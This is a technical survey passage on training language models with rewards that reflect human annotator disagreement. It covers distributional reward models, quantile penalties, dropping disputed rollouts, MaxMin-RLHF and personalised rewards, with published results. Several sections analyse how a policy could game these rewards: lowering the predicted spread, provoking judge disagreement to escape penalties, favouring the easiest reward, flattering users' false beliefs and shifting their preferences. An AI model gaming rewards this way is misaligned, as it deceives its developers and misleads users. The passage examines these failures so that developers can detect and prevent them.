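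A policy trained with RLCR on carefully collected majority labels would thus learn to report near certainty on items that divide people 60–40, and it would be perfectly calibrated against those labels. If the answer key never changes and the policy memorises it, the calibrated confidence is also 100%. The policy would learn to report 0.6 only if the developer draws a new annotator's answer each time or the policy has to generalise from many similar items.

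With the votes at hand, a developer can reward the share itself. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, did this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. The policy gives a label, a reason and a confidence. One part of the reward is

1 − |stated probability of a label − share of annotators who chose it|

On the 6–4 item, answering A with confidence 0.6 earns 1 and answering A with confidence 1 earns 0.6. Answering B with confidence 0.6 implies a 40% share for A, so it earns 0.8. A language model determines the other part of the reward by comparing the stated reason with a reference that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the votes. On divided items, this part gives more weight to explaining why people might disagree.

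The absolute difference works well when the vote share is accurate, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. With a single vote per item and a true split of 60–40, stating a probability of 0.6 gives an average error of 0.48 and stating 1 gives 0.40, so the policy would learn to claim certainty. With four votes, the best stated probability is 0.5. The data sets have three to six annotators per item, so some distortion is likely. Squaring the difference would make 0.6 the best answer however many votes there were.

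The table shows the average gap between the probabilities stated by Qwen3-8B and the annotators' shares.

| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 |
| The same, then a reward for matching the majority | 0.218 | 0.247 |
| Supervised, with reasons and confidences based on the votes | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| The same, then a reward for matching the majority | 0.151 | 0.162 |
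| Full method, with the reward for matching vote shares | 0.146 | 0.147 |

Most of the improvement came from supervised training on the votes, before any reinforcement learning. The new reward added a little more, and accuracy on the majority label didn't fall. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the policy learned to exploit the model that judged its reasons.

### Does RLVR make models worse at predicting disagreement?

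If training on single answers teaches a model to treat every question as having one right answer, the model may also be worse at predicting where people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which reason at length in the style that RLVR produces, with RLHF models built on the same base models, which answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. They tested 60 set-ups on data about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses, combining these three ways of answering with five model sizes, two ways of obtaining a probability, and prompts with or without examples.

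On items where at least a third of the annotators dissented, the RLVR-style models came closer to the vote shares in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of comparisons but were better at ranking items by how much people disagreed in only 40%. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Step-by-step reasoning did help the RLHF models, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

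Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, the RLVR model's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on mathematics and code could plausibly explain the RLVR model's focus.

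The difference looks larger in the 18% figure than in the averages. The table gives the average distance from the vote shares on high-disagreement items, for prompts without examples.

| Data | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, step by step | RLVR-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
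| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The RLVR-style models did worse than RLHF models that reasoned step by step, but better than RLHF models that answered directly on four of the five data sets. With examples in the prompt, they kept that advantage on only one. None of the three groups did well. The researchers chose items on which the minority share was between a third and a half, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. The test therefore favours any model that keeps its probabilities near 50%, whether or not it has recognised a dispute.

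The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward either. DeepSeek made the four smaller R1 models by supervised training on the large R1 model's outputs, so they learned the reasoning style without being trained with RLVR themselves. They also differ from their RLHF counterparts in much of their other training.

Lu and colleagues later ran a cleaner test, starting from one supervised model and adding only a reward for matching the majority label. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with and without the training on reasons and confidences, for four comparisons per task. On sentiment, the gap from the annotators' shares grew in all four, by 0.002 to 0.023. On sarcasm, it grew in two and shrank in two. (Some published figures for offensive language are identical for the two models and may be errors.) The reward for a single answer therefore did slight harm on sentiment and no consistent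 harm on sarcasm, but the models had only one short round of training on the same kind of item. That is weak evidence about long RLVR training on mathematics and code, which the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had gone through, and neither study tested a current frontier model.

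## Reward models that keep disagreement, and how to optimise against them

Disputes about tone, length or refusals rarely have a known correct answer, so the reward usually comes from a reward model. A standard reward model gives each response one number, which can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that six people love and four dislike. A distributional reward model instead predicts a range of values for each response. The developer must then decide how to reduce that range to the single number that reinforcement learning needs.

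### A range of values for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. In its simpler form, the model predicts a mean μ for each response and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's valuations differ. If the valuations follow a bell curve, the probability that a comparison favours A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

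where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When an annotator picks A, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

If A wins a vote 6–4, it may be slightly better or very divisive, and comparisons with other responses can show which. Suppose two responses both have a mean score of 0, one with σ = 0.5 and the other with σ = 4. Against a weaker response (mean −1, σ = 0.5), the first wins 92% of comparisons and the second 60%. Against a stronger one (mean 1, σ = 0.5), they win 8% and 40%. A response that wins about half its comparisons against both weaker and stronger responses probably divides people.

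The other form is a histogram. The model chooses from evenly spaced values u₁, …, uₙ and gives each a probability. The loss when an annotator picks A is

−ln Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) p(uⱼ | B) w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If A has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, while B is always worth 5, the sum is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. Unlike a bell curve, a histogram can show two separate camps.

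Both losses treat the values of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both. Two paraphrases of one divisive answer might each have σ = 4. People who like one will like the other, so most would call the pair a tie. If a tie means a difference of less than half a point, the independent model predicts ties only 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues add a correlation ρ, which changes the expression under the square root to σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. With ρ = 0.99, the predicted share of ties rises to 62%. They set ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, and also train the model to distinguish slight preferences from significant ones.

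### Disagreement is different from lack of data

The spread that these models predict need not shrink as data accumulates, because more votes only make the estimate of a 60–40 split more precise. An ensemble instead estimates the uncertainty that comes from scarce data, because its reward models' predictions differ most where data is scarce and tend to converge as data accumulates. If five models all predict a 60–40 vote, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the prediction, even though people disagree. Conversely, a single distributional model may predict a narrow spread for an unfamiliar response just because its training data contained nothing similar. A developer who needs both estimates can train several distributional models. The average of their variances estimates disagreement among people, and the variance of their means estimates the uncertainty from scarce data.

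The predicted spread also doesn't show whether people hold different views or are just inconsistent. Finding out still requires repeated judgments from the same people.

### How well the predicted spread matches people

At the level of a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the variation between responses' means with the variation within each response:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

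A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the reward model's input. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture of both. The histogram model's figures were lower, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, although neither was given any information that the labels followed two objectives.

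Identifying which individual pairs are contested is harder. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could do this, ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

| Reward model | Contested pairs, MultiPref (AUROC) | Contested pairs, HelpSteer2 (AUROC) | Matches annotators' choices, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% |
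| Mean and variance, improved loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% |
| Predicted shares of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – |

The improved model predicts preferences as well as a standard one and is better at identifying contested pairs. But its AUROC is 0.615, so it still ranks a random uncontested pair as more contested than a random contested one about 38% of the time. A filter based on it would discard many uncontested pairs and keep many contested ones.

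The most extreme predictions are more useful. Zhang and colleagues used the model of rating shares to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, by how likely their responses were to receive both a 1 and a 5. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were underspecified requests.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that reward values follow a particular curve. Its model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Each run produces one possible reward, and 32 runs produce a distribution that can have several peaks. The earlier *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts a fixed set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the distribution fall. Wang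 and colleagues note that these predictions can contradict each other, as when the 20% quantile is lower than the 10% quantile.

In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high helpfulness scores from human raters. The diffusion model predicted separate peaks for 63.2% of these polarised responses and for 55.5% of all responses whose ratings differed by at least two points. But it also did so for 37.6% of responses whose raters agreed to within a point. If the tested responses had the same mix as the whole data set, nearly half of the multi-peaked predictions came from responses on which raters nearly agreed. Some of those may be real disputes that a handful of raters missed, but separate peaks are still only weak evidence that raters fall into opposed camps.

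Developers can also train a single score to reflect disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) subtract a margin m from the reward gap inside the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the chosen response has to win by more when people agree. To set m, they had a Llama 3 model vote ten times on each pair. A unanimous vote gives m = 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and an even split gives 0. On 106 pairs with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of the vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with one right answer, it stayed at 0.80. They didn't train a policy, and a small reward gap gives little protection if β is small, because the policy will still choose the higher-scoring response almost every time.

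### Choosing which part of the range to reward

The simplest choice is to optimise the mean, which ignores the spread. A cautious developer can optimise a low quantile instead, so that a response scores well only if almost nobody would rate it badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile on the jailbreak test described earlier, with reward models trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

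| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the low quantile, the distributional models chose harmful responses more often than the standard one did. Using the low quantile cut the histogram model's rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%. This probably helped because a harmful answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and a low quantile gives the bad score more influence. The test only compared each reward model's scores for pairs of existing responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy to search for responses that the low-quantile reward would overrate.

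In other disputes, caution can suppress an answer that most people want. Suppose ten people judge three responses. Six value the divisive response at 10 and four value it at 0. Nine value the popular response at 10 and one values it at 0. All ten value the bland response at 5. The standard deviations are 4.9, 3 and 0 respectively. The last column shows what share of people must value a response at 10, with the rest at 0, for it to beat the bland one.

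| Reward | Divisive | Popular | Bland | Support needed to beat bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | more than 50% |
| Mean − 0.4σ | 4.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 | about 69% |
| 1% quantile of a bell curve (mean − 2.33σ) | −5.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | about 96% |
| 1% quantile of a histogram | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | about 99% |

With the strictest rule, a minority of just over 1% can veto an answer that everyone else likes. That may be right when they object that the answer helps someone build a weapon, but it would be absurd when they object to bullet points. The quantile should therefore depend on what people disagree about, which the spread doesn't show. The table also assumes that the reward model captures how much people value each response, which can be learned from ratings but generally not from comparisons alone.

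Wang and colleagues tested a mild penalty for uncertainty when choosing the best of several responses, scoring each by mean − 0.4σ. With 32 candidates, the penalty raised the average score on a set of correctness tests from 57.64 to 57.80, and all of its gains were below 0.4 points. Their model's spread (σ) was more useful for deciding when to abstain. Discarding the 30% of decisions the model was least certain about raised accuracy on another benchmark by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

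### Exploiting the predicted spread

A penalty on predicted spread gives the policy a second number to exploit. The policy can raise its reward by increasing the predicted mean or by reducing the predicted spread, and the predicted spread can fall even if people disagree as much as before. For example, if annotators rarely disagreed about training responses that opened with a neutral summary, the reward model may predict a smaller spread for any response with that opening, including a divisive one.

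If the opening lowers the predicted σ by one point, the reward rises by 0.4 under the mild penalty and by 2.33 under the 1% quantile of a normal distribution. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the opening by e⁴ ≈ 55 under the mild penalty and by more than ten billion under the 1% quantile. A stronger penalty on disagreement therefore increases the reward a policy can gain by exploiting errors in the predicted spread. Taking the largest spread predicted by several models would help with errors they don't share.

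Best-of-32 selection applies little of this pressure, because the policy isn't trained on the selected responses. Wang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning against their diffusion reward model. The policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained against two standard reward models. But they recommend summarising the reward distribution by its mean for ordinary RLHF, so this run probably didn't test a penalty on spread.

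A developer could check for exploitation by collecting fresh ratings from several people at intervals during training. If the predicted spread of ratings falls while people's actual ratings remain as divided as before, the policy is exploiting that estimate.

### Dropping disputed rollouts

Another option is to learn nothing from a rollout when its judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this in GRPO training with two AI judges. If the judges' ratings on a five-point scale differ by more than a threshold, the method replaces that rollout's reward with the average reward of the undisputed rollouts in its group, which makes the rollout's advantage zero.

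A zero advantage doesn't leave the balance between responses unchanged. Take a group with one divisive rollout, two bland ones and one poor one:

| Rollout | Average reward | Advantage if kept | Advantage if the divisive one is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 6 | +0.91 | 0 |
| Bland | 5 | +0.39 | +0.82 |
| Bland | 5 | +0.39 | +0.82 |
| Poor | 1 | −1.69 | −1.63 |

Dropping the divisive rollout reverses the order, so training now favours the bland answer over the divisive one. This happens because the poor rollout pulls the undisputed average below 5. If the group contained only divisive and bland rollouts, every reward would be 5 after the replacement and training would favour neither.

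A policy can avoid a negative advantage by making judges disagree, though it can't earn a positive one this way. If one judge correctly marks a dangerous answer down and the other praises it, the answer goes unpenalised because they disagree. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard these cases.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with rubrics and eight rollouts per prompt. One version also weighted each judge by 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is calculated from the probabilities the judge gave to each rating. A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1, and one that splits it equally between 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.5.

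| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.257 |
| Best single judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.364 |

The gains look substantial, but other runs were less consistent. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, dropping disputed rollouts from a plain average gave 0.295, worse than either judge alone. Changing the threshold also had erratic effects. On a smaller set of prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of rollouts dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. Chance differences between training runs could explain why dropping 2% hurt but dropping 5% helped. They could also account for some of the headline gain, because the published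 margins of error for HealthBench reflect the choice of prompts and not repeated training. On science questions, where the researchers repeated training five times, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini in training and again to grade the HealthBench answers. When they regraded the answers with a model from another family, their method still came first. But these grades can't show whether the policy moved towards answers that the two graders agree on and people don't.

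### Protecting the worst-off group

If the developer knows who cast each vote, separate groups can have separate reward models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. When nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to, a version of expectation-maximisation infers the groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its annotators, and repeats. Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, this procedure can treat a consistent minority as a separate group instead of as unreliable annotators.

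On the 6–4 item, suppose A is worth 1 to the six and 0 to the four, and B the reverse. If the policy answers A with probability q, the groups' average rewards are q and 1 − q. Ignoring the KL penalty, the worst-off group does best at q = 0.5, so the policy gives each answer half the time. It would do the same with 99 people against one. If a compromise C is worth 0.55 to everyone, the policy will always give C. With 99 people against one, always giving C yields an average reward of 0.55, whereas always giving A would yield 0.99.

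The method also needs information that votes don't contain. Adding 1 to every score in the reward model for the group of six changes none of its predicted votes. But the six now look better off whichever answer the model gives, so the algorithm optimises only for the group of four and always answers B. Developers therefore need a common zero, such as each group's average reward under the reference policy. They also need a common scale, because a group whose members vote less consistently will have smaller reward gaps even if its members care just as much.

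Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, prompting it with different preferences for each group. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, that accuracy fell to 42.0%. The next table shows how often each trained policy beat the starting model according to each group's preferences, for three pairs of groups.

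| Reward | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, groups equal | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Single, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |
| Worst-off group | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

The worst-off rule did better for both groups in every pair, but its reward models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the first row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the first group gained 1 to 2 points and the second gained 2 to 8, in a test with only 50 prompts. The clustering algorithm sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but real people's tastes may not fall into two distinct types.

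Small groups are hard to serve well. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which most simulated annotators liked positive film reviews and the rest liked short ones. The minority needed to make up about 20% of the data before the method came close to treating the groups equally, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. If a group supplies 2% of 10,000 comparisons, its model has 200 to learn from, and its statistical error is about seven times as large as with all 10,000.

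This makes the worst-off rule vulnerable to exploitation. The algorithm optimises against the reward model of whichever group has the lowest estimated reward, and if that group is a small minority, its reward model is the least accurate. The policy could then raise the minority's measured reward with responses that the minority would dislike. The win rates above don't test for this directly, because they come from finished policies and equal groups.

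Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by having all groups share one layer of the reward model. This layer learns the features people have in common, so each group needs only its own weights for those features. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with separate models. The shared layer could help a policy less if the minority cares about something that hardly affects anyone else's votes.

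### Adding rewards together

Developers could instead add the groups' rewards, but the policy may then learn to maximise whichever reward is easiest to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using rewards for correctness and brevity. Suppose a full solution is right 60% of the time and is never short, while a bare guess is always short and never right. The full solution earns an average total reward of 0.6 and the guess earns 1, so guessing earns more even though the developer wants both correctness and brevity.

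Li and colleagues prove that in a simple model with one hard and one easy reward, a policy trained with GRPO always ends up favouring the easy one, even if it starts out favouring the hard one. The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for satisfying one than for satisfying neither. In their experiments, normalising each reward separately didn't prevent this collapse, and giving the easy reward, brevity, a lower weight only delayed it.

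Their remedy counts brevity only when the answer is correct. Under this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

The experiments didn't involve groups of people, but the same imbalance could arise between groups. If one group wants short answers and another wants accurate detail, the first is much easier to satisfy reliably. The remedy doesn't transfer directly, because making one group's reward depend on another's would give the second group priority. The researchers' automatic method for choosing the main reward wouldn't solve this problem. It trains briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, which would tend to favour people whom the starting model already serves well. Conditions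 that all groups accept, such as factual accuracy, are better candidates for the main reward.

### A reward for each person

Taken to its limit, this approach gives every user a separate reward. On the 6–4 item, a policy conditioned on the user's taste can give A to the six who prefer it and B to the other four. Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making the majority worse off. She cites a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others.

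A developer can personalise rewards without a complete model for each person. One approach splits the reward into a part that everyone shares and a smaller personal part. Another stores a small set of extra weights per user, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from a single GPU. Learning a simple preference may also take little data. If a user belongs to one of two equally common types and chooses that type's answer 80% of the time, the majority of five choices identifies the type about 94% of the time. More detailed preferences take more choices to learn, and a new user has no earlier choices to learn from.

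Personalisation also removes the check that other people's ratings provide. Suppose a user holds a false belief and rates an answer that confirms it at 9 and one that corrects it at 3. Nine other people each rate the same answers at 2 and 7. The average across all ten is 2.7 for confirmation and 6.6 for correction, so an aggregated reward favours the true answer, while this user's personal reward favours the flattering one. This can happen even if the reward model predicts the user's ratings perfectly, so more data wouldn't fix it.

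A policy could also raise its reward by changing users' preferences. If training uses ratings collected over many months, the policy earns more reward when people come to prefer answers that are easy to produce. Gârbacea warns that systems may gradually shift preferences in commercially or politically useful directions and could trap people in filter bubbles. Her position paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

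She proposes personalising style, tone, length and technical level, while holding accuracy and safety to the same standard for everyone. The rule from Li and colleagues suggests one way to build this into the reward, by counting the personal part only when an answer meets the shared standard. The policy could still exploit errors in whatever judges accuracy. A direct test would be to ask the trained policy the same factual questions on behalf of users with opposite beliefs, and check whether the facts in its answers change along with the style.
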